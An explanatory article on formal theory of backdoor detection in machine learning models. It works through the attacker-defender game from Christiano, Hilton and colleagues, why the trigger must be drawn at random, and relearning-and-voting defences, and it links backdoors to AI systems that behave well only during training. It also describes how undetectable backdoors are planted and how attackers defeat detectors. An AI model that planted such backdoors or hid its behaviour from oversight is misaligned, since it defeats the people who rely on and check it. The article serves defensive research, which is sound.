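# Why formal guarantees against backdoors need a randomly sampled trigger

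## What game do the formal results describe?

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a modification that changes the model's behaviour on certain rare inputs, called triggers, and leaves it unchanged on almost all others. The attacker knows the triggers, which are hidden from the people who rely on the model. Research on backdoors has been mostly experimental, and neither attackers nor defenders have gained a lasting lead. A smaller body of theoretical work examines which defences can be proven to work.

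*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside company to train a loan classifier. The classifier reads an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or rejects the loan. The company builds the classifier so that a tiny change to an application, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, always produces an approval, and then sells the method to applicants.

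The bank will test the classifier, most likely on past applications that the company never saw. This measures average accuracy, which a backdoor barely changes. Suppose that one ordinary application in a million sets off the backdoor. The probability that ten thousand random tests all miss it is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 99 per cent. A million tests would still miss it more than a third of the time, and the company can make the trigger even rarer.

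### Inspecting the model or checking the input

The bank could instead examine the classifier itself and try to decide whether it has a backdoor, with no suspicious input to go on. This is called model inspection, and much practical work takes this form. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA in which teams searched finished models for planted backdoors, mainly using two methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters without running the model, and it works best on small networks. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computation, but it held up better as models grew. Detecting backdoors in large language models remains an unsolved problem, partly because there are too many possible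 texts to search. The teams also found that networks can pick up trigger-like weaknesses from their training data with no attacker involved, which makes it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some training methods an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can find, even by inspecting all the model's weights and training data.

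Runtime detection is the more modest task of deciding whether one given input is a trigger for one given model. The bank checks each application as it arrives and can hand any it flags to a loan officer. It no longer needs to decide whether the classifier as a whole has a backdoor.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2025) chose runtime detection in *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation*. They were motivated by an analogy with AI systems that behave well only during training. They decided against inspection because of the undetectable backdoors just described. They also argue that runtime detection is enough when the attacker gets only one opportunity to modify the model, since a defender who can still act when the input arrives effectively moves last.

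### The moves

The game has an attacker, a defender, and a neutral referee who makes the random draws. Inputs are strings of n bits, and every function in the game maps an input to 0 or 1. The functions come from a fixed class F, such as all decision trees up to a certain size or all circuits up to a certain size.

1. The attacker chooses an input distribution D, the probability distribution from which ordinary inputs come, and an original function f from F.
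2. The referee draws the trigger x* at random from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and chooses a backdoored function f*, which must also belong to F.
4. The referee tosses a fair coin. On heads the defender receives f and a fresh random input x from D. On tails the defender receives f* and x*. The defender must say which of the two pairs it is, by answering "accept" for the original function with an ordinary input or "reject" for the backdoored function with its trigger.

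The attacker may not choose just any f* in the third move. The backdoored function has to be ε-valid, which means that it meets two conditions:

Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε for x drawn from D, and f*(x*) ≠ f(x*).

The first condition keeps the backdoor rare by requiring that f* differ from f with probability at most ε on an input drawn from D. The second makes it a backdoor by requiring that f* differ from f on the trigger. If the attacker submits a function that violates either condition, the defender wins on tails regardless of how the defender answers.

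A small example shows how the conditions limit the attacker. Let F contain the rules that approve every loan amount between two limits and refuse all others. The attacker makes D uniform over the whole amounts from 1 to 1,000 and picks as f the rule that approves 200 to 700. Let ε be 1 per cent, so that f* may differ from f on at most ten amounts. If the referee draws 698 as the trigger, the attacker can lower the upper limit to 697. The new rule is valid because it differs from f on only three amounts. If the referee draws 450, no valid f* exists. An interval that excludes 450 must also exclude everything below it or everything above it, which changes the decision on a quarter of all inputs. With this D and f, a valid f* exists for 40 of the 1,000 possible triggers, the ten nearest amounts on either side of each limit. A richer class would let the attacker succeed on more triggers. For example,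 if the rules could include a single exception, the attacker could change the decision on 450 alone.

The definition can also cover models that output more than a single 0 or 1. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, the group's plain-language account of the paper, suggests reading a larger model's output one bit at a time. The definition also extends to functions with numerical outputs. In that case, the average squared difference between f and f* must stay below ε, and the two must differ by at least 1 on the trigger.

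### What each side knows

The attacker knows the defender's detection strategy in full and can choose any f and f* in F to defeat it. An attacker who can only add bad examples to the training data cannot choose the function directly, as Kaneko notes in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026). Letting the attacker pick D and f is a deliberate worst case. In most applications nobody hostile chooses the original function, but ARC justifies the rule on the grounds that the defender may be unable to assume much about that function.

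The defender sees the complete description of the function they receive, whether a program, a circuit or a list of network weights. They also get the input, the function's answer on it, and the values of ε and δ (the defender's allowed failure rate, defined below). They can draw as many random inputs from D as their running time allows, each labelled with an answer.

Those labels come from the function under suspicion, so if that function is f*, the defender never sees f. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) single out the source of the labels in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* when they compare the game with their own setting, in which some defences use correctly labelled examples from the world. In the bank example, the defender can run the delivered classifier on any number of typical applications but has no record of which borrowers repaid.

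### The definition

Christiano and colleagues call a class F *ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ* if there is a detection strategy, meaning an algorithm that may use random choices, that wins the game with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. "Every attacker" is shorthand for the worst possible choices at each of the attacker's moves. Written out, the condition runs as follows:

There is a detection strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ, averaged over x* drawn from D, even if the attacker sees each x* and then picks the f* in F that makes the strategy least likely to win. The same strategy works for every D and every f in F.

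The order of the phrases in the definition determines the rules of the game. The strategy comes first, so a single strategy has to work for every distribution and every function in the class, and a defence tailored to one bank's classifier does not qualify. The choice of D and f comes before the average over x*, so the attacker commits to them without having seen the trigger. "Lowest" is inside the average, so the attacker may fit f* to the trigger that was drawn. Because the definition averages over triggers, a strategy can satisfy it while failing badly on some of them, as long as their total probability under D is small.

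Nothing here limits the defender's computing time, but a stricter notion does. A class is *efficiently defendable* if some strategy runs in time polynomial in n and 1/δ and reaches confidence 1 − δ whenever ε is below one over some fixed polynomial in n and 1/δ. The bound on ε is needed because a larger ε lets the attacker alter more of the function, and outside trivial cases no strategy, however slow, works for every ε.

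### Two ideas from learning theory

Much like a learning algorithm, the defender has a supply of random labeled inputs. The results about the game use two standard ideas about learning.

One is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how rich a class of functions is. A class *shatters* a set of points if its functions can label those points in every possible way. The VC dimension, written d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. The interval rules shatter the amounts 300 and 600, because an interval can contain both, neither, or either one alone. But no interval contains 300 and 600 without also containing 450, and the same problem arises with any three amounts, so d is 2. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give this example in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* and add that unions of up to s intervals have dimension 2s. Their main theorem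 is that random examples suffice to learn a class to any desired accuracy, whatever the distribution, exactly when d is finite. The number of examples their bound requires grows in proportion to d once d is large. ARC notes that for neural networks, d is similar to the number of parameters.

The other idea is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). A learner sees random inputs labelled by an unknown function from the class and must produce a hypothesis that is probably approximately correct. "Approximately correct" means that the hypothesis disagrees with the unknown function on at most a small fraction a of inputs, and "probably" means that the learner fails to produce such a hypothesis with probability at most b. The class is efficiently learnable if one algorithm does this for every function in the class, every distribution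 and every choice of a and b, in time polynomial in n, 1/a and 1/b. Blumer and colleagues give the example of learning what counts as a man of "medium build", defined by a range of weights and a range of heights that form a rectangle on a chart. The learner draws the smallest rectangle around all the medium-build examples so far. This guess can only be too small, and it is off by more than a only if the sample has missed a strip along one of the four sides that holds at least a/4 of the probability. This means that (4/a) ln(4/b) examples are enough, or 176 men for an error of at most 10 per cent with a 5 per cent chance of failure.

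The VC dimension measures how many examples a learner needs, not how long it takes to process them, so a class can have a modest VC dimension even though no efficient algorithm can learn it. Valiant pointed to cryptography as the likely source of such classes. If a cipher is secure, anyone with the key can easily compute its encryption function, but no efficient algorithm can learn that function from examples.

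### What counts as winning

Any defender can win at least half the time by tossing a coin, or by always answering "accept", which is right whenever the referee's coin comes up heads. So a confidence of 1/2 comes free. To see why it is also worth nothing, suppose that the attacker always supplies a valid f*. Let p be the probability that the defender answers "reject" on the backdoored function with its trigger, and q the probability of the same answer on the original function with an ordinary input. The defender's chance of winning is

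½p + ½(1 − q) = ½ + ½(p − q).

At a win rate of 1/2, p equals q, so the alarm goes off as often for honest applicants as for those who bought the recipe, and the bank learns nothing from it. At a win rate of 99 per cent, the rates of missed triggers and false alarms add up to at most 2 per cent.

The even odds are only a scoring convention, and triggers would be far rarer in practice. If one application in a million is a trigger, a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent produces about ten thousand false alarms for every trigger. A practical defence therefore needs a δ very close to zero.

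Most of these rules favour the attacker, who picks the distribution and both functions knowing the defender's strategy. The exception is the second move, in which the referee draws the trigger after the attacker has fixed f and before the attacker chooses f*. A dishonest company would decide which applications get approved, but in the game the attacker can influence the trigger only through D. Why must the draw be random, and why must it happen at that point?

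## Why does the defender lose when the attacker picks the trigger?

Two loan classifiers could agree on every application except one, which the strict classifier refuses and the lenient one approves. Someone may have planted the approval in a copy of the strict classifier, or removed it from a copy of the lenient one. The two functions alone don't show which behaviour was planted and which was a rare but natural part of the model.

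The game's validity conditions depend only on how often f and f* differ and whether they disagree on the trigger. Swapping f and f* changes neither, so the conditions don't distinguish "f* is f with a backdoor added" from "f is f* with an exception removed". ARC gives this symmetry as the reason for drawing the trigger at random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would look for two functions that agree on most inputs and pick an input on which they disagree.

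The symmetry alone does not show that the defender loses, because the defender receives an input along with the function. If the trigger looked unusual, the defender could reject it for that reason. To keep the defender from doing better than chance, the attacker needs a backdoored function that looks like an ordinary original, a trigger that looks like an ordinary input, and no visible connection between the two. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which the attacker achieves this perfectly, using one of the simplest function classes.

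### Functions with a single exception

Let the inputs be strings of 20 bits, so that there are N = 2^20 = 1,048,576 of them, and let D be uniform over these inputs. For each input a, the indicator function 1_a equals 1 on a and 0 on every other input. Let F contain all N indicator functions. Let ε = 2/N, which allows f* to differ from f on two inputs.

The attacker draws two inputs a and b at random and plays

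f = 1_a, x* = a, f* = 1_b.

The original lock opens to code a, and the altered lock opens to code b instead. The two functions disagree only on a and b, which are exactly 2/N of the inputs, so f* meets the first validity condition. It meets the second because f(a) = 1 and f*(a) = 0.

On heads, the defender receives f, a lock with a random code, and a fresh random input, which is an unrelated code to try on it. On tails, the defender receives f*, a lock that opens to b, and x*, which is the code a. Since the attacker drew a and b independently, this is also a lock with a random code and an unrelated random code to try on it.

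The draws of a and b coincide with probability 1/N, and then f and f* would be the same function, which is not a valid play. If the attacker simply drew again, the lock would never open to the given code on tails, but would open with probability 1/N on heads. The defender could then win with probability 1/2 + 1/(2N) by accepting when the lock opens and rejecting otherwise. Christiano and colleagues avoid this by changing f instead. When a and b coincide, the attacker keeps f* = 1_a and x* = a, and sets f = 1_c for a random c different from a. The play is valid because f*(a) = 1 and f(a) = 0, and heads and tails now give the defender exactly the same distribution.

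The defender therefore answers "reject" equally often on heads and on tails, whatever rule they follow. This makes p and q in the win-rate formula equal, so the defender wins half the time. More computing power would not help, because there is no difference between the cases to find. The labelled examples don't help either, since the defender already has the complete function. The attack also needs no cryptography and hides nothing inside the function, so anyone can read off which input is the exception.

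This attacker can act at random even though the definition concerns the worst possible choices. If the defender's strategy wins half the time on average over all the attacker's draws, it wins half the time or less against at least one particular draw. The attacker knows the strategy and can look for that draw.

Christiano and colleagues call this an extreme failure for the defender, given how simple the class is. Its VC dimension is 1, because no indicator function equals 1 on two different inputs, so the class cannot shatter any pair of points. Under the actual rules of the game, a class with a VC dimension this low is easy to defend whenever ε is small.

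### Changing the timing

For the same class, the outcome depends heavily on when the attacker learns the trigger. In the table, D is uniform and ε is 2/N throughout.

| How the trigger arises | What the attacker plays | Defender's best win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker picks it | f = 1_a, x* = a, f* = 1_b | 1/2 |
| The referee draws it and shows it to the attacker before f is fixed | f is the indicator of x*, and f* = 1_b | 1/2 |
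| The referee draws it after the attacker has fixed f | f = 1_a, and f* is the indicator of x* | 1 − 1/N |

Drawing the trigger at random doesn't help the defender if the attacker sees it before choosing f. The attacker in the previous example already chose the trigger at random, so it makes no difference if the referee draws it instead. The attacker waits for x*, builds f around it, and chooses f* without regard to it. Christiano and colleagues present their example with this timing to show why the attacker must not see the trigger while selecting f.

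The outcome changes if the attacker must commit to f = 1_a before the referee draws x*. The drawn x* differs from a in all but one case in N. In those cases f(x*) = 0, so a valid f* must equal 1 on x*, and the only such function in the class is the indicator of x*. On tails, the defender therefore receives this indicator function together with x*, the one input on which it equals 1.

The defender receives a function f' and an input x', and can reject exactly when f'(x') = 1. On heads, this rule fails only if the random input is a, which has probability 1/N. On tails, it fails only if the trigger is a, which forces the attacker to move the exception elsewhere and again has probability 1/N. The defender therefore wins with probability 1 − 1/N, losing about one game in a million. No rule does better against an attacker who picks a at random.

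The attacker also chooses D, and could make the exception common. If a had probability 1/2 under D, the rule would raise a false alarm on half of ordinary inputs. But an f* that moved the exception away from a would then differ from f on at least half of inputs, far more than ε allows. The defender can therefore estimate from random samples how common x' is, and reject only when f'(x') = 1 and x' is rare. The failure rate then stays close to ε for any D.

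Requiring the attacker to fix f before choosing the trigger would not be enough, because they could plan the trigger in advance and build f to suit it, as in the first row of the table. If the referee instead drew the trigger after the attacker had fixed both functions, f and f* would disagree on it with probability at most ε, so f* would nearly always fail the second validity condition. The defender could then accept everything and lose at most a share ε/2 of the games. The game is therefore nontrivial for both sides only if the referee draws the trigger after the attacker fixes f and before they choose f*.

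The defender never sees f together with the trigger x*. On heads they see f with a fresh input, and on tails they see f* with x*. An attacker who knows x* before fixing f can therefore fit f to x* and leave f* unrelated to it, so the defender never sees the connection. If the attacker has already committed to f, they have to fit f* to x* instead, and the defender sees those two together on tails. Christiano and colleagues describe the order of the draws as "the key symmetry-breaking assumption".

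### Planted and natural exceptions

A random trigger helps the defender even when f has exceptions, meaning inputs where it equals 1. Suppose the class contains every function with at most 1,000 exceptions among the N inputs. The attacker may choose an f with a thousand exceptions, but a uniformly drawn trigger misses all of them with probability of about 99.9 per cent. If the defender finds that f'(x') = 1, the exception almost certainly belongs to f*, so rejecting in that case still wins at least 99.9 per cent of the time. If the attacker chose the trigger, it could make f* by removing one of f's thousand exceptions and adding a new one at a random input, then use the removed one as the trigger. With the same repair for coincidences as before, the defender could again do no better than guess at random.

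Trained models do have exceptions that nobody planted. *Securing Code Understanding* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked for them in language models that process computer code and had been trained in the standard way on clean data. The researchers used trigger inversion to search for short sequences of tokens that push a model towards a particular answer when added to a piece of code. These natural triggers were widespread across 44 combinations of model, task and target answer. They were weaker than deliberately planted triggers, but inputs that contained them were deeply mixed in with clean inputs in the model's internal representations, which makes those inputs hard to pick out. Chen and colleagues trace the triggers partly to biases in the training data, such as a variable name that happens to occur mostly in defective code.

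These triggers are patterns that affect many inputs, whereas the game has a single input x*. But attribution is just as difficult, and this shows in how detectors perform. Reese and colleagues counted the clean models that at least half of the competing teams' best detectors failed to recognise as clean. In nine of the first twelve rounds of the IARPA programme, these made up between 4 and 14 per cent of all clean models. The evaluators suspected natural weaknesses but did not confirm that the misjudged models had any. In one round, half of the misjudged models had been trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of eleven possible training sets. That set might produce natural weaknesses, or the detectors might work badly on models trained on it. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) similarly concludes that when an attacker may have poisoned the training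 data, planted triggers are indistinguishable from natural features without assumptions about the data.

The game avoids the question of what is natural by defining a backdoor as a deviation from f, whether or not it does harm. Suppose the original loan classifier approves one fraudulent application through an accident of training, and the company delivers a version that refuses it. The delivered version is the better classifier, but it counts as backdoored in the game, and the defender must reject it on that application. A dangerous exception in f itself does not count as a backdoor, and a defender who flags it when the coin lands heads loses.

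Other definitions use a different reference point. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (2018), which proposes using backdoors as hidden watermarks to prove who owns a model, requires the answers on trigger inputs to differ from the true labels. Under that definition, a change that corrects an error is not a backdoor.

A planted behaviour can also be harmless without correcting anything. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of French-English language models whose developers planted two triggers for other researchers to study, each a sequence of three Latin words. One makes the model switch from English to French, and the other from English to German. In the largest model, with 24 billion parameters, the triggers worked in at least 99 per cent of the tests. Compared with the same model without the planted examples, this model has a backdoor in the game's sense, even though switching languages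 does no damage.

Because of this reference point, a win in the game shows that the defender can recognise a change made for the sake of x*, but not whether f was safe to begin with. Christiano and colleagues have some hope that one of their strategies, which averages the answers of many functions close to the given one, could also detect "backdoors" in f itself, which is more than the game requires.

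### Classes that survive a chosen trigger

ARC writes that a defender who faces a chosen trigger can "in general" do no better than chance. The qualification is needed because some function classes leave the attacker only one possible trigger. For example, if a class contains only the function that is always 0 and the indicator 1_a for one fixed input a, the two functions differ only at a, so the attacker has to use a as the trigger.

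The defender rejects exactly when x' = a. This catches every valid trigger, whichever of the two functions the attacker makes the original. On heads, it raises a false alarm only when the random input is a. With a uniform D over N inputs, the defender wins with probability 1 − 1/(2N) without looking at the function. As before, if the attacker chooses a D under which a has probability above ε, the defender should stop rejecting a, because no valid f* exists.

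The two functions are as symmetric as the indicators were, so nobody can tell from the pair alone which is the original. The defender still wins because it can recognize the trigger. This class has VC dimension 1, as does the class of all indicators, so VC dimension does not determine whether a class can withstand chosen triggers.

The defence extends to other small classes. Suppose that F has k functions, and call two functions neighbours if they differ on at most a share ε of inputs under D. The defender, who has unlimited time and can estimate these shares as precisely as they like, rejects x' if some neighbour of f' gives a different answer on it. On tails, f is a neighbour of f* and disagrees with it on the trigger, so the defender always rejects. On heads, f has at most k − 1 neighbours, each of which accounts for at most a share ε of false alarms. Ignoring small estimation errors,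 the defender wins with probability at least

1 − (k − 1)ε/2.

For two functions this is 1 − ε/2, however the attacker picks the trigger. For the N indicators with ε = 2/N it is only 1/N, which is worse than a coin toss and so no guarantee. This is because all the indicators are neighbours of each other, and at every input at least one of them disagrees with f'.

The class of interval rules for loan amounts is not defendable against chosen triggers, though most of the rules a bank would actually use are easy to protect. In the earlier example, where f approves loans from 200 to 700, only the 40 amounts closest to the two limits, out of 1,000, can serve as triggers. A defender who rejects any amount that close to a limit of the given rule catches every trigger, with false alarms on 4 per cent of ordinary applications, and wins 98 per cent of the time against a chosen trigger. But the attacker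 can instead choose an f that approves only one amount, a, and an f* that approves only another, b. These rules differ on 0.2 per cent of amounts, well within the 1 per cent that ε allows, and the attack on the indicators works unchanged.

### When the defence collapses

What do the classes that fail have in common? A sufficient condition follows from the definition of the game in a few lines. It is a derivation and not a published theorem. Fix a distribution D, and suppose that for some probability distribution P over the functions in F the attacker can do the following:

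1. Draw a function h from P and, independently, an input t from D.
2. Find a function g in F that differs from h on t, and on at most a share ε of all inputs.
3. Make these choices in such a way that g, over many repetitions, also follows the distribution P.

The attacker then plays f = g, x* = t and f* = h. They have first drawn the backdoored function and its trigger as if they were a clean pair, then looked for an original function that makes the play valid.

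On tails, the defender receives h, a function drawn from P, and t, an independent input drawn from D. On heads, the defender receives g and a fresh input x. By step 3, g also follows P, and x is independent of g because the referee has only just drawn x. The two cases have the same distribution, so no strategy wins more than half the time. The attacker selected g to differ from h at t, so g usually depends heavily on t, but this does not help the defender, who never sees g and t together.

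Under the real rules, the attacker must fix f before the referee draws the trigger, so they cannot carry out these steps in this order. Some classes are rich enough that the attacker can still get the same result by drawing f first and then changing it only at x*. This happens when ε is large relative to 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class.

The condition does not have to hold exactly. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, treat detection as a matter of deciding which of two probability distributions produced the evidence. They study models trained on partly poisoned data, but the standard bound they use applies here too. Even a detector that knows both distributions must err with probability at least

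½ − ½·TV,

where TV, the total variation distance, is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any one event. Pichler and colleagues also point out that it is not enough to require the clean and backdoored distributions to differ, since they can differ by as little as one likes. In the game, suppose that g follows a distribution at total variation distance η from P, and that step 2 fails with probability κ because no suitable g exists. The defender's win rate is then at most ½ + ½(η + κ).

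The attack can fail at step 2. In the two-function class it almost always does, because a random t is rarely the input a and the functions agree everywhere else, so κ is close to 1. If P contains only wide loan intervals, step 2 fails for about 96 per cent of amounts. For the indicators, a suitable g always exists.

Christiano and colleagues describe another class for testing the condition. Each member is a function from a collection of random functions, except that it gives a prescribed answer on one special input. Anyone can read the special input directly from the function's description. When the referee draws the trigger after f, the attacker almost always has to make x* the special input of f*, so the defender only needs to read the description and reject if x' is the special input.

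An attacker who picks the trigger can defeat this check by following the three steps. They take a random function r and two random inputs, a and b. The backdoored function f* is r with its answer flipped at b, the original function f is r with its answer flipped at a, and the trigger is a. If a and b are the same, the attacker flips f at a different input instead, as before. Whether the defender receives f or f*, they see a function with its answer flipped at a random input, along with an unrelated random input. The check finds nothing wrong with f* at a because the answer at a is flipped in f, which a defender given f* does not have.

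## Where do the defender's guarantees use the random trigger?

A defender who knew the original function's answer on the given input could catch every trigger by comparing it with the received function's answer. If f' is again the function the defender receives and x' the input, then f'(x') equals f(x') on heads and differs from it on tails whenever f* is valid.

On tails the defender doesn't have f, but can learn a great deal about it from f*, which agrees with f on almost all inputs. Christiano and colleagues describe two strategies that use f' to predict f(x'). For decision trees they give a faster strategy, based on how f' computes its output. They prove a guarantee for each strategy, and each proof has a step that fails if the attacker picks the trigger.

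### Predicting a label from random examples

As an example of prediction, suppose a loan rule f approves amounts from 200 to 700, out of 1,000 equally likely amounts. A learner sees 20 random amounts with f's decisions and has to predict the decision on one more random amount, x. It predicts approval only if x is between the lowest and highest approved amounts in the examples, inclusive.

This rule never approves an amount that f refuses. It errs only when f approves x and x lies below or above every approved example, which makes x the lowest or highest approved amount among the 21 (the 20 examples plus x). All 21 amounts are independent draws from the same distribution, so x is no more likely than any of the others to be the lowest or highest approved amount. The probability of an error is therefore at most 2/21, or about 9.5 per cent.

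*Predicting 0, 1-Functions on Randomly Drawn Points* (Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, 1988) generalised this kind of argument. For any class with VC dimension d, it gives a predictor that sees m − 1 labelled examples and errs on the next random input with probability at most d/m, whatever the distribution and whichever function in the class supplies the labels. The intervals have d = 2, so m = 21 gives the 2/21 above.

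The general predictor, which Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2022) describe in *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal*, builds a graph from the m − 1 examples and the new input. Each vertex is one way the class can label these m inputs. An edge joins two labellings if they differ on exactly one input, and the predictor gives every edge a direction. The known labels match either one labelling or two that are joined by an edge. The predictor labels the new input using the only match or, if there are two, the one the edge points to.

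The predictor errs only when the arrow leads away from the true labelling. Haussler and colleagues proved that the arrows can be directed so that at most d lead away from any labelling. So if each of the m inputs were left unlabelled in turn, the predictor would get at most d of them wrong. The unlabelled input is equally likely to be any of the m, so the predictor errs with probability at most d/m. *Adversarial Online Classification with a Preview* (2026) points out that this predictor achieves the best possible order of expected error, and that its answers need not fit any single function in the class.

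The bound is on the error averaged over both the examples and the new input. It holds for an input drawn from D independently of f, but the error on a particular input can be far higher. For example, the highest amount that f approves is 700, and the learner gets it right only if 700 is among the 20 examples. It is missing with probability 0.999^20, or 98 per cent, so the learner is nearly always wrong on 700 even though it errs on fewer than one in ten random amounts.

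### Relearning and voting

Christiano and colleagues build their main defence on this predictor, with a voting argument that they take from work by Hanneke and colleagues on data poisoning. The defence sets no limit on the defender's computing time. Their theorem gives the best confidence that any strategy can reach as

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε)),

where Θ(dε) stands for a quantity that lies between two fixed multiples of dε. In explicit terms, the defender can always reach 1 − 15dε, and for every strategy there is an attacker who holds it to 1 − ½(d − 1)ε. Either figure gives way to 1/2 when it falls below that. A class is therefore defendable with confidence close to 1 exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d.

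The defender's strategy has four steps:

1. Draw m − 1 random inputs from D and label them with f'.
2. Give these examples to the predictor and ask for its answer on x'.
3. Repeat the first two steps r times, with fresh examples each time.
4. Reject if more than half of the r predictions differ from f'(x').

ARC describes this as "distillation plus ensembling". Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an old one, and ensembling combines the answers of several models. The defender hopes the new models will recover f without learning the backdoor, because random examples seldom include the few inputs on which f* and f differ.

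A larger sample makes the predictor more accurate, but it is also more likely to include an input where f* differs from f. Such an input carries a label that f would not have given, which can mislead the predictor about the trigger. Christiano and colleagues set the sample size m just above 1/(5ε), which keeps the probability that a sample contains such an input at or below 1/5.

Suppose a class has d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, so f* may differ from f on one input in 100,000. Then m is about 20,000. With labels from f, the predictor would err on a random input with probability at most 100/20,000, or 0.5 per cent. The chance that the sample contains an input on which f* and f disagree is at most 20,000 × 0.00001, or 20 per cent. A defender who relied on one prediction could miss a fifth of all triggers because of these disagreements alone.

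The vote fixes this because the samples are independent, so with many of them the contaminated share stays close to its expected value, which is at most 20 per cent. With 2,000 votes, the probability that it reaches 25 per cent is at most e^(−10), or about 0.005 per cent. The majority is right if fewer than a quarter of the votes come from contaminated samples and fewer than a quarter would be wrong even with f's own labels.

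The proof uses Markov's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, to bound the votes that would be wrong with f's own labels. If predictions fail 0.5 per cent of the time on average, at most 2 per cent of triggers can make a quarter or more of the votes fail, since 4 × 0.5 = 2. On heads, the defender raises a false alarm only if more than half of the votes are wrong, which happens for at most 1 per cent of ordinary inputs.

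| What can go wrong | Bound for d = 100, ε = 0.00001 and 2,000 votes | Holds for a chosen trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| On heads, most votes are wrong on the ordinary input | 1% | Yes |
| On tails, a quarter or more of the samples contain an input where f and f* differ | 0.005% | Yes |
| On tails, a quarter or more of the votes would be wrong even with labels from f | 2% | No |

Heads and tails are equally likely, so the defender wins about 98.5 per cent of games. This matches the general formula, which gives 1 − 15 × 100 × 0.00001 = 0.985. The upper limit for this class and ε is about 0.9995.

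Only the last row of the table depends on how the trigger arises. The false-alarm bound concerns a fresh random input, which the referee draws after f is fixed in every version of the game. The contamination bound relies on disagreements being rare and the samples being independent, and it applies to any valid f* and any trigger. But the 2 per cent comes from the d/m bound, which treats x* and the m − 1 examples as m independent draws from D, all labelled by f. This holds if the referee draws x* after f is fixed. The attacker's later choice of f* doesn't matter here, because this part of the argument concerns what the predictor would output given f's labels. If the attacker picks x*, the trigger is no longer interchangeable with the examples, and the bound does not limit the error at x*.

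For the indicator functions f = 1_a and f* = 1_b with trigger x* = a, no sample labelled by f* indicates that f(a) = 1, so the votes predict 0 at a. Since f*(a) is also 0, the defender accepts the trigger.

The defender's strategy fails in the same way on the loan rules. Suppose the attacker picks 700 as the trigger and submits an f* that approves 200 to 699. Every relearned rule refuses 700, as f* does, so the defender accepts the input. For these two functions, the cruder strategy of rejecting any amount close to a limit would catch 700, but for the indicator functions no other strategy does better.

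More votes would not help in either case, because all the votes concern the same input. Voting does help when the errors are concentrated on a few unlucky samples. Aden-Ali and colleagues constructed a version of the predictor that errs this way, for functions that equal 1 on at most one input. Its average error rate over samples of n examples is of order 1/n, but roughly one sample in n misleads it so badly that it errs on a constant fraction of inputs. A vote over fresh samples would outweigh those rare failures, but not failures concentrated on a single input, which is the situation an attacker creates by choosing a hard input as the trigger.

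### What the attacker can do with a random trigger

The limit of 1 − ½(d − 1)ε comes from an attack that follows all the rules of the game, including the random trigger. The attack is strong because the attacker controls D.

Suppose again that a class has d = 100, and let ε = 0.00001. The class shatters some set of 100 inputs, so it contains a function for every possible labelling of them. The attacker picks one of these inputs, s, and gives it a probability of 0.99901, leaving 0.00001 for each of the other 99. The attacker then chooses f by setting its label on s to 0 and tossing a fair coin for its label on each of the other 99 inputs.

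The referee then draws x*. If x* is s, the attacker has no valid move, because changing the answer on s would change it for almost all inputs. If x* is one of the other 99, the attacker submits the function that agrees with f everywhere on the set except x*. This changes the answer on exactly a share ε of inputs. The new function is still a list of 99 fair coin tosses, independent of where the trigger lies, because a reversed fair toss is still fair. The defender therefore sees a random labelling and one of the 99 rare inputs on both heads and tails, and can only guess.

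The defender should therefore accept s and can do no better than chance on the other inputs. The referee draws one of those other inputs with probability 0.00099, and the defender loses half of those games, so its win rate is about 0.9995. As ε grows, the attacker can move more probability from s to the other inputs. Once ε reaches 1/99, the attacker can move all of it, and the defender wins only half the time.

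Relearning fails here because the labels on the other inputs give no information about the label on x*. If the function class is rich enough, the attacker can choose an f that nobody could predict on a random input, and a random trigger is then as hard for the defender as one the attacker chooses.

The defender's guarantee rises above 1/2 only when ε is below 1/(30d), whereas the attack brings the defender down to 1/2 only when ε reaches 1/(d − 1). The theorem does not determine who has the advantage between these two values. For a neural network with a billion parameters, and d of about the same size, the guarantee would require f and f* to differ on fewer than one input in thirty billion. ARC concedes that bounds based on the VC dimension are notoriously weak for neural networks, but the defence works by learning, so it benefits whenever learning does better in practice than the bounds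 predict.

### Efficient learners and efficient defenders

The general predictor takes exponential time because it searches through the possible directions of the edges in its graph. But the voting argument requires only a method that predicts f well on random inputs. If a class is efficiently learnable, the defender can train a hypothesis on random examples and evaluate it at x'. Christiano and colleagues conclude that every efficiently learnable class is efficiently defendable.

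To reach confidence 1 − δ, the learner must return a hypothesis that errs on at most a share δ/12 of inputs, and it may fail to do so with probability at most δ/12. A prediction is then wrong with probability at most δ/6. Slightly more than 200 ln(1/δ) votes are enough to handle contaminated samples.

The rule for "medium build" from Blumer and colleagues, a range of heights and a range of weights, illustrates how much data the defender needs. For δ = 1 per cent, the learner may err on one man in 1,200 (a) and fail once in 1,200 attempts (b). By the formula (4/a) ln(4/b), it needs about 40,700 examples. The defender needs 922 votes, each with its own sample, for a total of about 37.5 million labelled examples. To keep contamination at 20 per cent, ε must be below about 1 in 203,000. These numbers are large for such a simple class, but they grow only polynomially as δ shrinks.

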